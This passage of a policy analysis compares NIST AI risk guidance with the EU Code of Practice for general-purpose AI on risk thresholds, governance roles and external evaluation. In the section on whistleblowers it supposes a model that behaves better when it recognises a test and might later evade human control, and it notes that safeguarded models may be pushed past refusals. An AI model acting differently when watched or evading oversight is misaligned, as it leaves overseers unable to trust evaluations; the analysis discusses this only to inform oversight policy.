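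Ten runs are too few to establish that the model crossed the threshold between April and May. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such tests (176 out of 1,024). A result of 3 out of 10 could therefore easily come from a model that has already reached the tier.

A confidence interval expresses the same point as a range. Roughly, the 95% interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The figures below use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method, which assumes that the runs are independent.

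| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April: 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| May: 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |
| Hypothetical: 9 of 30 | 30% | about 15% to 49% |

The April and May intervals both contain the threshold, so the April test could not show that the model was below the tier, and the May test did not prove that it was above it. The two results also don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better at the task, because two versions that both succeed about half the time would differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. With the same 30% success rate, the developer would need about 30 runs before the top of the interval fell just below half.

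Suppose the NIST-aligned developer had adopted 50% as its tolerance under MAP 1.5. In April, its observed rate of 30% would have been below the tolerance, but the interval would have extended well above it. MEASURE 2.6 calls for the developer to demonstrate that the residual risk is within the tolerance, and a careful reader could argue that 3 out of 10 doesn't demonstrate this. The margin of safety suggested in NIST AI 800-1 supports that argument. A conscientious developer would probably run more tests or restrict the model. But NIST doesn't specify whether to compare the observed rate or the top of the interval with the tolerance, so a less cautious developer could record the uncertainty, decide that 30% was low enough and release the model to everyone.

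By May the observed rate would have exceeded the tolerance. Under NIST's guidance, the developer would then hold the model back until it had strengthened its safeguards. The developer could also conclude that its original tolerance was too strict, raise it to 70% and document the reason. This might be bad practice, but it would be consistent with MAP 1.5.

A signatory would have had less discretion in April. The Code doesn't prescribe a 95% interval or any other statistical method, but it requires the safety margin to account for uncertainty in the assessment. A model that had already reached the tier would have a one-in-six chance of a result this low, and a signatory that ignored this would struggle to call its margin appropriate. It could treat the tier as reached and restrict access, or it could do more runs. It could also build the margin into the threshold by applying the restrictions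 at an observed rate such as 25%, and the April result would then have triggered them at once.

More runs would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. The model might succeed more often with better tools or more time, so a signatory whose 30 runs produced an upper limit of 49% would still have almost no margin for under-elicitation. The test could also overstate the danger, because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it. The signatory can make this argument, but it has to do so explicitly and support it.

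After the May result, a signatory would have had to treat the tier as reached, apply the tier's safeguards, and assess the model again. It would also have needed a higher tier that the model hadn't reached, perhaps one based on attacks against a defended network. Arguably, the signatory should have started preparing in April, since a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten and is still improving can foreseeably reach five.

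The Code makes it fairly likely that a signatory would notice such a change. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves. Measure 1.2 lists several possible bases for these points, including training compute, time, stage of development and user access. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as regulatory thresholds measured in floating-point operations, which appears to be a misreading.

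Reaching the tier wouldn't rule out every form of release. Measure 5.1's examples of safety mitigations include staged access, which can mean giving access only to vetted users. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has signed the Code, restricted Mythos to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Anthropic made that decision under its own criteria, so the decision doesn't show how the company would have applied the invented tier.

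### When a competitor has already released a comparable model

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under these provisions, known as marginal-risk clauses, developers judge a model by the risk it adds to what already exists. OpenAI included one in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The company said it might adjust its requirements in such a case, but only after confirming that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

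These clauses have some justification. If criminals can already download a model that completes the simulated attack in 7 runs out of 10, restricting another model with the same ability may protect few people. The restriction may also deprive defenders of a useful tool and send customers to the less careful competitor.

However, the baseline changes with every release. Suppose each developer accepts a new model if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Five such releases could raise the total risk by 61%, even though every model passed its test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, citing work by Alaga and Chen, and warns that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Developers may also relax their safeguards in response to a competitor's model that later proves less capable than it looked or is withdrawn.

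Measure 4.1 contains no exception for competitive pressure. A signatory must find each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable, and a competitor's unsafe release doesn't make either acceptable. The Code relieves signatories of some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", but the comparison is with a reference model that counts as safe.

The signatory taskforce discussed marginal-risk clauses at its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. The AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, according to the German publication Digital Magazin. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026), a briefing for the trade association techUK, reports the AI Office's position that developers could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards. The briefing advises companies to read this position carefully because it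 makes the clause considerably narrower than people sometimes suggest.

The published summaries differ slightly on what the clauses allow. Maiziere describes a provider matching a competitor that has pushed the frontier of capabilities by releasing an unsafe model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes more broadly a provider changing its safety approach in response to competitors. Both say the clauses apply only in exceptional circumstances. Digital Magazin adds that a provider must document which competing model it is using as a reference and which checks it will still carry out. The other summaries don't mention this requirement, so it may be the magazine's own inference.

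The AI Office therefore hasn't ruled these clauses out, which is something of a concession given the wording of Measure 4.1. It doesn't seem to have explained which circumstances are exceptional. Competitors release more capable models every few months, so a new release by itself can hardly count as exceptional. A developer would presumably need evidence that attackers could obtain and use the other model, and that its own release would add little to the harm. The AI Office's position isn't law, but recital (i) says signatories are to interpret the chapter in accordance with the office's guidance on the AI Act. A report of a taskforce meeting is at least a good indication of what that guidance would be.

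NIST has set no comparable limit. NIST AI 800-1 encourages developers to consider how much a model adds to what malicious actors can already do with existing tools. This is a reasonable way to measure misuse, but it is also the main argument for a marginal-risk clause. A developer could change its risk tolerance because of a competitor's release, document the change, and remain within the AI RMF. However, NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present includes no exception for competition, so a developer would find it harder to use the marginal-risk argument for a risk it had classified as catastrophic.

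### The objection that developers set their own tiers

Signatories also choose their own criteria under the Code, which weakens the contrast with NIST. In the worked example, the developer could have set the tier at 90% and released the model in both April and May. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers determine for themselves how much risk is acceptable. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk, and argues that this will make it difficult for the AI Office to compare results between companies.

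Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions that depend partly on the providers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she objects that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

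The usual reply, which CSET makes, is that signatories define their criteria in advance and so cannot flexibly adjust their tolerance as a release approaches. In July 2025, CSET also cited recent assessments by others in which almost no leading developer appeared to have defined its acceptable risk thresholds, so a written commitment would improve on industry practice.

This reply is right, but a signatory can still change its tiers. Measure 1.3 allows updates to the Framework if the signatory keeps a changelog describing how and why it made them. The signatory must then give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. A developer that raised its threshold from 50% to 90% in the week after a bad test result would have to explain the timing to its regulator, whereas under MAP 1.5 it would only have to explain it internally.

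The signatory also has to justify the level it chose. Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers and an argument that using them keeps the risks acceptable, so the AI Office can object to the argument as well as to any failure to follow it. For a threshold of 90%, the developer would have to explain why a model that completes the attack in four runs out of five is safe to release to everyone. A good explanation is hard to imagine, since an attacker can simply try again. The requirement also partly answers Martino Lena's complaint, because signatories must tell the AI Office where they set the threshold and why, though they don't necessarily have to tell the public.

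Much of the objection still holds. The AI Office has no official figure to compare a signatory's threshold against, and two signatories could set quite different thresholds with good arguments for each. The Code gives the regulator more control over the reasons for a decision and over when a developer can change its criteria than over how much risk Europeans bear. NIST's guidance gives no regulator control over any of these.

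### What the NIST-aligned developer would have to add

The NIST-aligned developer would have done much of the work needed to match Commitment 4, but not all of it. The table shows how this part of its gap analysis for the AI Office might look.

| Part of Commitment 4 | What NIST's guidance supplies | What the developer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable tiers | A documented tolerance and go/no-go thresholds | Tiers based on capabilities for every systemic risk, including loss of control |
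| A tier not yet reached | Planning for future misuse | A defined level beyond the current model, with the safeguards it would call for |
| Justification | A record of residual risk | An argument that the tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable |
| Safety margin | A suggested margin for misuse | A margin for every systemic risk, covering all three kinds of uncertainty |
| Decision | A determination on whether to proceed, and advice to stop if risk is unacceptable | A firm rule against proceeding, followed by new safeguards and another assessment |

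Article 55(1) doesn't mention tiers or margins, so the developer could still argue that it meets the underlying duty. Its case would be strongest for CBRN weapons and cyber offence, where a developer that had carefully followed the Generative AI Profile and NIST AI 800-1 could show the AI Office thresholds, test results and a margin of safety. If it had also refused to release models that failed its own tests, the remaining differences would be mostly in presentation.

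It would have a weak case on loss of control. None of the three NIST documents would have led it to define an unacceptable level of this risk, so it would have no criterion to apply and could hardly show that it had assessed the risk properly. Its case on manipulation would be somewhere in between. Following the profile's category on information integrity, it would have done some relevant testing, but it probably would not have set a measurable limit on the model's ability to manipulate people.

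Most of the additions would cost little for a company that already runs extensive tests. It would have to document more, run more trials near its thresholds and set its safety margin before seeing the results. Addressing loss of control would require research. The firm rule against proceeding could cost the most, because the developer would have to follow it even when a model was ready to sell and a competitor had just released something similar.

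## The texts compared: who inside the company is responsible

A developer's criteria for acceptable risk do little good unless someone with enough authority applies them to release decisions. Under both NIST's guidance and the Code, the developer should make clear who that is and involve its top executives. The Code also describes an arrangement in which the executive who monitors the risks isn't involved in running the research or products that create them. NIST's guidance doesn't require that separation.

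### Roles and culture in the Govern function

GOVERN 2 is the AI RMF's category on accountability. Under GOVERN 2.1, the organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk and makes them clear to individuals and teams. Under GOVERN 2.2, it trains staff and partners to carry out their duties. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. GOVERN 4 covers culture, and GOVERN 4.1 calls for policies and practices that foster critical thinking and put safety first.

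These outcomes would improve many companies. An engineer who discovers that a model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent should know whom to call, and that person should be trained to respond. But an organisation can achieve all four outcomes with almost any distribution of power. For example, if everyone knows that one vice-president builds the models, interprets the tests and recommends the release, the roles are documented and clear.

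Most of the Generative AI Profile's suggested actions under GOVERN 2.1 concern incidents, such as deciding who communicates about them and checking that the people who respond have the right skills. The profile also suggests involving national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks, and protecting whistleblowers. Under GOVERN 4.1, it suggests procedures for oversight by senior leadership, lawyers and compliance staff throughout a system's life, but doesn't specify how independent these overseers should be of the people they oversee.

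NIST recognises the conflict of interest elsewhere. MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The AI RMF also describes it as best practice to separate the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them. The Playbook suggests separating the management of development from the management of testing, which is close to what the Code describes. However, the Playbook is optional, and a separate testing team satisfies MEASURE 1.3 even if the testers and the builders report to the same manager.

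Guidance written for large models can also leave open who inside a company is responsible. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AI RMF for developers of such models. Its high-priority step under GOVERN 2.1 is for a company to take on the risk management tasks for which it has enough information or capability to act, or has much more than others in the supply chain. This helps divide work between a model's developer and, for example, a bank that builds a product on the model. None of the profile's high-priority steps concerns how executives within one company divide the work.

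### The Code's four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three measures, on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory defines four responsibilities for systemic risk:

- **Oversight** is the supervision of the company's processes for assessing and mitigating risk.
- **Ownership** is the management of the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
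- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners to assess and mitigate risks, and checking how they do it.
- **Assurance** means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, grounds for confidence that the processes are adequate.

The signatory allocates these responsibilities across the board, the executives, the operational teams, and any internal or external assurance providers, such as an audit department or third-party auditors. The Code calls the board the "management body in its supervisory function" and the executives the "management body in its executive function", terms familiar from EU banking law. These terms apply both in countries such as Germany, where large companies have two separate boards, and in the United States, where executives and outside directors usually sit on one.

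The allocation of responsibility has to suit the company's structure and complexity, so the Code doesn't prescribe a single organisation chart. But it presumes that a signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if the signatory meets all the conditions below, as appropriate for the risks of its models.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Variation for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member may have primary responsibility |
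| Ownership | Executives who also run activities that may create systemic risk, such as the head of research or head of product, and the managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who isn't also responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk | At least one executive has this task |
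| Assurance | A relevant party, such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

The head of research therefore remains responsible for the models' risks. But another executive, who has no launch of their own to protect, now assesses those risks and monitors how the head of research deals with the results.

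This presumption is much narrower than the one that comes with a harmonised standard because it concerns only one measure of the Code. A signatory can depart from the conditions without automatically breaching Measure 8.1. If its head of research monitors the risks, for example, it would lose the presumption and have to show that its own allocation was suitable. A large developer would find this hard to show, particularly because the independence of staff who assess risk counts as a sign of a healthy culture under Measure 8.3.

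The variation for smaller companies doesn't repeat the ban on combining roles, so a start-up whose chief scientist also monitored risk could apparently still rely on the presumption. This is a reasonable concession to companies with few executives, but the number of people a developer employs has little effect on how dangerous its model is.

### Resources

Under Measure 8.2, the signatory's management bodies oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get the resources they need, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. It makes sense to include computing power because testers often need the same specialised chips as the researchers training the next model. A chief risk officer who could hire 20 more testers but had no guaranteed computing time might have to ask the head of research for permission to run a test.

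NIST covers resources more briefly than the Code does. GOVERN 2 calls for the appropriate people to be "empowered, responsible, and trained", and MANAGE 2.1 calls for the organisation to consider the resources needed to manage risk. Neither mentions computing power or gives the board a role in allocating it. NIST is more explicit about training, since Commitment 8 has no direct counterpart to GOVERN 2.2.

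### Risk culture and whistleblowers

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code's examples of indicators include leaders communicating the Framework clearly to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. A bonus that depended only on launching by a certain date would presumably count against a company on that last indicator. Other examples are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them, that they use the internal reporting channels, and that the company acts on their reports.

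The remaining two indicators are about whistleblowing. The company tells its workers every year about its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website. It also doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Under the Code, retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and a hostile work environment.

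The indicators in Measure 8.3 are only examples, so a signatory that misses one doesn't necessarily breach the measure. But the AI Office can use them to request evidence, such as survey results or records of what happened to internal reports. GOVERN 4.1 has a similar aim but includes no indicators, though a company could use those in Measure 8.3 to achieve it.

The Generative AI Profile also suggests protecting people who report, based on a reasonable belief, that the organisation is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a specific risk to public safety with solid empirical support. The requirement for empirical support could matter a great deal for advanced models. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test, and worries that it might later evade human control. Her observation may be accurate, but few people would say the risk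 itself has solid empirical support. A company that applied NIST's wording strictly might not protect her, whereas the Code's indicator would cover her if she took the information to the authorities.

Some whistleblower protection is compulsory whether or not a developer signs the Code. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act. Recital (d) of the Code confirms that Measure 8.3 doesn't affect these obligations. A NIST-aligned developer must therefore follow the national laws that implement the directive wherever they apply. Those laws may do little for a researcher in San Francisco, whereas the Code's indicator on retaliation isn't limited to employees in Europe.

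### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

Measure 8.1 still leaves some questions open, such as whether a chief risk officer may report to the head of research. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. The catalogue entry names no individual authors and lists only the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

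The study follows the usual methods of EU law, interpreting the text by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding provisions and related laws, and the purpose of the rule. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that an interpretation should make a rule effective in practice. It describes how the three measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

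A lawyer who applied these methods to the chief risk officer's reporting line would probably reach a stricter answer than the literal one. Read literally, the presumption only prevents the monitoring executive from also being responsible for research or products, so a chief risk officer who reported to the head of research would qualify. But the Code places both executives in the executive management body and treats independence as important. The rule's purpose also counts against this arrangement, since it is hard to monitor someone who decides your pay. Reporting to the chief executive would cause less difficulty. The chief executive is ultimately responsible for research too, but the condition limits only the monitoring executive's own responsibilities.

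The study isn't binding, because it is neither legislation nor a formal decision. Signatories have agreed to follow AI Office guidance when they interpret the chapter, but it isn't clear that a research report about the Code counts as such guidance. Still, the study comes from the department that supervises providers, so they would be wise to have a reason ready if they depart from its checklist.

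### Two organisation charts for the same developer

A hypothetical developer has 2,000 employees, too many to qualify for the variations for smaller companies, and a 40-person team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. These details and both charts are invented.

In the first chart, the chief executive approves every release and is formally responsible for decisions about risk. The head of research reports to the chief executive and runs the teams that train models and the team that tests them. The testers didn't build the model and have their own manager, who sends the results to the head of research. The head of research decides what the results mean and recommends whether to release the model. The board hears about AI risk in a general presentation once a year. The company has documented everyone's role, trains its staff, encourages them to raise doubts and protects whistleblowers.

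This company meets GOVERN 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.1, and its separate testing team meets MEASURE 1.3. But it doesn't qualify for the Code's presumption, because the only executive who monitors the risks also runs research, no board committee or other independent body oversees the process, and the board gets no assurance that the process works.

In the second chart, the head of research still runs the training teams and owns the risks of the models they produce. The head of product owns the risks from how the company offers those models to customers. Both delegate parts of this work to their managers. The testing team now reports to a chief risk officer, who sits on the executive committee, reports to the chief executive and has no responsibility for research or products. The head of internal audit checks whether the whole process is adequate, with help from outside specialists where appropriate.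 The head of internal audit reports to a risk committee of three outside directors.

The second company meets all four conditions. It has added one executive, a board committee and an audit programme, while the 40 testers can keep doing the same work. As a signatory, it would also describe these responsibilities in its Framework, so the AI Office would know who held them.

The difference would show when a test result was awkward. A model reaches the invented cyber tier from the previous section when it completes a simulated attack in half of its runs. Suppose that three weeks before launch, the new model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. The manager of the testing team wants another 20 runs, which would delay the launch by a week.

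In the first company, she has to persuade the executive who promised the launch date. If he refuses, the chief executive may learn only that the model scored below the threshold. In the second company, the chief risk officer can use her own computing budget to order the extra runs. If the head of research objects to the delay, she can take the dispute to the chief executive, and the risk committee can ask about it afterwards.

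The monitoring executive might still lose the argument, since the presumption doesn't require the company to give her a veto and the chief executive also cares about sales. But the chief executive would at least have to overrule a senior colleague's objection instead of never hearing it.

### Flexibility or separated roles

NIST has a good reason to let each organisation decide how to assign responsibility, because it writes for organisations of every kind. A hospital with three data scientists couldn't sensibly fill four separate roles. This argument is much weaker for a company that can afford to train a model with systemic risk.

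A better argument for flexibility is expertise. The people who best understand what a new model can do usually work in research, and the head of research can change a training run the same day. A separate risk department may hear about problems late or depend on the researchers for its information. The researchers may also begin to treat safety as somebody else's job. Having a chief risk officer doesn't guarantee good decisions either, since Lehman Brothers had one and still collapsed in 2008.

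Another objection is that detailed rules can become outdated or discourage innovation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a US libertarian think tank, makes this objection in analyzing a 2026 voluntary agreement between the White House and several leading AI companies. It praises the agreement for leaving companies free to adapt and to choose their own auditors. Yet the agreement requires each company to empower an internal team to ensure that the company implements its risk controls, hire an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and evaluate the auditor's reports. These roughly correspond to monitoring, assurance and oversight in the Code. The agreement, as the Cato Institute describes it, doesn't specify whether the head of research may run the internal team.

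Experience in finance supports separating these roles, which companies there have done for much longer. A review by FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, covers how financial companies manage risks such as technology failures and misconduct. It concludes that effective companies make the decision-makers closest to a risk responsible for it, with oversight and challenge from experts in a separate "second line". The Code's arrangement is similar, and it largely addresses the argument about expertise, because the head of research is still responsible for the risk and the researchers can't pass that responsibility to the risk department. The risk department must still exercise some judgement of its own.

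The review draws on discussions with practitioners, so it is evidence of what experienced risk managers think works, but it doesn't measure whether separation prevents failures. Banks can also learn from decades of losses, whereas a chief risk officer at an AI developer has few past incidents to learn from. This probably makes a second opinion more valuable, because decisions depend more on who interprets the evidence when it is less conclusive.

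Separation could also help the regulator. GovAI found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging findings about biological risk. If the AI Office wanted to know whether a worrying result had reached the top of the second company, it could ask the chief risk officer and the board committee for their records. In the first company, the records might go no higher than the head of research. For a developer of this size, the case for separation is stronger. The best argument for flexibility mostly concerns small companies, and the Code already makes allowances for them.

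### Whether the first chart would satisfy EU law

The NIST-aligned developer could fall short of the Code here without breaching Article 55(1). NIST's guidance would lead it to document roles, make executives accountable, train staff and protect whistleblowers, all of which count in its favour. But the guidance would also allow it to keep the first chart, which doesn't meet the Code's presumption and would be hard to defend as suitable for a large company.

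Article 55(1) contains no rule about who reports to whom. The Code cites recital 114 of the Act as part of the basis for Commitment 8, but the recital mentions "accountability and governance processes" only as an example of how providers might manage systemic risk. The first company has such processes.

The AI Office would therefore be unlikely to find a breach based on the chart alone, but it would have good reason to give less weight to the company's own risk assessments and to ask for the test results behind them. The developer could avoid most of this difficulty by moving its testing team under an independent executive, creating a board committee and setting up internal audit. These changes would take some power from the head of research, but unlike the missing work on loss of control, they wouldn't require new science.

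## The texts compared: independent external assessment

Even a chief risk officer who isn't responsible for a launch is paid by the company whose models she assesses. An outside evaluator can repeat the company's tests, try methods its staff hadn't considered, and report a bad result without risking a career there. The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators before they release a model, with two exemptions. NIST's guidance lets a developer use outside evaluators or rely on its own staff.

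### Internal experts and outside testers in NIST's guidance

The hypothetical developer's 40 testers satisfied MEASURE 1.3 because the outcome allows internal experts who didn't build the system to take the place of independent assessors. It also mentions consulting users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only as the organisation's own risk tolerance requires.

The Generative AI Profile goes a little further. Its suggested actions under MEASURE 1.3 include internal and external evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also include checking that the people who run these exercises aren't directly involved in developing the same model. NIST AI 800-1 also gives outside experts a role in testing for misuse and encourages developers to protect researchers who study a model's safety in good faith.

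The NIST-aligned developer would therefore probably invite some outsiders to test its model. But NIST doesn't specify how independent those testers should be, what access they need or which risks they should cover. The developer could hire a contractor that depends on it for most of its income, give the contractor two days with the public version of the model, and ask it to test only for offensive language.

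### What Appendix 3.5 requires

Under Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, both independent external evaluators and the signatory's own teams test the model for systemic risk. The external evaluators take part in the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market and repeat if later changes undermine its conclusions. The signatory can run the lighter tests at trigger points without external evaluators.

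The Code's glossary defines "independent external" in two parts. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, and contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies must protect that freedom. A consultancy that did not depend on the signatory for income would still fail the second part if the signatory could rewrite its findings.

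Commercial testing firms are harder to classify because somebody has to pay them. If any payment counted as financial dependence, hardly anyone except governments and charities could do the work. A firm that earned 5% of its revenue from the developer would presumably qualify as independent, while one that earned 80% would have a strong reason not to upset its client. The definition doesn't specify what share of revenue would make a firm dependent.

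Evaluators must also be adequately qualified. They need significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models, and appropriate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. Appendix 3.4 lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published and well-regarded evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field.

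The signatory has to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need that version because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power grid may still be able to, and an attacker may find a way past the refusal. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Evaluators also need enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineers who can fix software faults that could make a model look less capable than it is.

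A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests unless the evaluators expressly permit it. Otherwise it could learn the questions and train its next model to do well on them, which would make the next evaluation much less informative.

### The exemption for a similarly safe or safer model

A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the signatory compares with a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 sets conditions for both kinds of model.

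The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The signatory must have sufficient visibility into the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this visibility for the signatory's own models and for any others on which it has all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

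The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, such as better tools or weaker safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and nothing else suggests one.

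The signatory applies these tests to each risk separately, with a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. Suppose a signatory's assessed model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark and 45% on a biology benchmark, while its successor scores 72% and 44%. The signatory needs outside evaluators for cyber offence. It may not need them for biological risk if the successor also meets the other two conditions.

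The exemption is sensible because expertise is scarce. Developers often release smaller and cheaper versions of models they have already assessed, and a month of outside testing would add little for most of them. But the exemption also covers access to models after release under Measure 3.5, so a developer that applied it too broadly could shut out independent evaluators before and after launch.

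The developer itself makes the comparison, and lightweight benchmarks may miss new dangers. A reference model from before July 2025 may also never have had a thorough outside evaluation. This is less worrying for the most advanced models, since most flagship models in late 2026 would score higher than one from early 2025.

A series of small improvements could be a bigger problem. If a developer disregarded a one-point gain in each new model, the tenth successor would score ten points above the original. The Code seems to prevent this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the steps that an exempted model skips are described in Appendix 2.2 as parts of that assessment. On this reading, a model that skipped outside evaluation can't serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to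 find another or complete the missing steps for the model that relied on it.

### The exemption when no evaluator is available

The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint adequately qualified independent evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI developers by the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises this condition as "reasonable efforts", which omits the requirement to start early. A developer that wrote to three laboratories a week before launch and received no reply wouldn't qualify.

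Twenty business days for the search and another 20 for the evaluation add up to eight weeks. A developer can start searching while still training the model, so outside evaluation need not delay the release by the full eight weeks if the developer plans ahead. The offer to evaluators presumably has to include the access and time that the Code requires. Otherwise a developer could avoid the requirement by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

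A signatory that uses this exemption must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much weight to give the missing evaluation. In the earlier cyber example, a developer that restricted access at a 25% success rate to leave a safety margin might have to lower that threshold to 20%.

### Access for evaluators after release

People keep finding new ways to use a model after its release, so Measure 3.5 provides for continuing outside research. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

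- the most capable versions on the market with regard to the risk in question
- the chains of thought of those versions, if available
- the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards against that risk, with their chains of thought where available

Evaluators might use the model over the internet, on the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies. The developer may also publish the parameters for download, where appropriate. The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, and it may give fewer people access to the more sensitive versions. The exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies here, but the exemption for a failed search for evaluators doesn't.

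The measure also bars signatories from suing evaluators or cutting off their access in retaliation for their tests or for publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the signatory may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. An evaluator who found a reliable way to make a model design a pathogen would have good reason to wait for a fix. If the finding were only embarrassing, the developer would have about six weeks to prepare its response.

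NIST AI 800-1's advice on protecting researchers has a similar purpose to Measure 3.5. But a developer following NIST's guidance might promise not to sue people who test its public product and still never offer them the version without safeguards. It would need a new programme to provide that access and match this part of Measure 3.5.

### Outside reviews of security

The Code is less strict about who checks a developer's defences against theft. Appendix 4.5 calls for independent external validation of security "if internal expertise is inadequate", through regular outside reviews as appropriate, so a developer with a strong security team can do much of this work itself. The developer must also frequently red-team its networks and physical access controls, and run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws in its public-facing systems.

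The signatory judges whether its own expertise is adequate, but the Code gives some idea of the attackers it should consider. The signatory's security goal must cover hostile groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer whose staff couldn't realistically simulate such an attack would have trouble calling their expertise adequate.

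The NIST-aligned developer is in a better position on security than on model evaluations. It already guards its model against theft under NIST AI 800-1, and if it has enough skilled security staff, the lack of an outside security review doesn't conflict with the Code.

### The AI Office's work on evaluators' qualifications

The AI Office has begun to clarify the Code's broad terms. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. It sought people with experience of high-quality model evaluations, a strong record in AI governance, or both.

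The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended the online meeting on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which accompanied the workshop report on 21 October, the office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Participants were generally positive but raised questions and concerns, suggested clarifications, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence.

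A score suits financial independence better than a yes or no, since a firm can depend on a client to varying degrees. It could also help developers predict whether the AI Office would trust a particular evaluator. However, organisations that already evaluate models stand to benefit from criteria that favour them over newcomers, so their approval isn't strong evidence that the system is right. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

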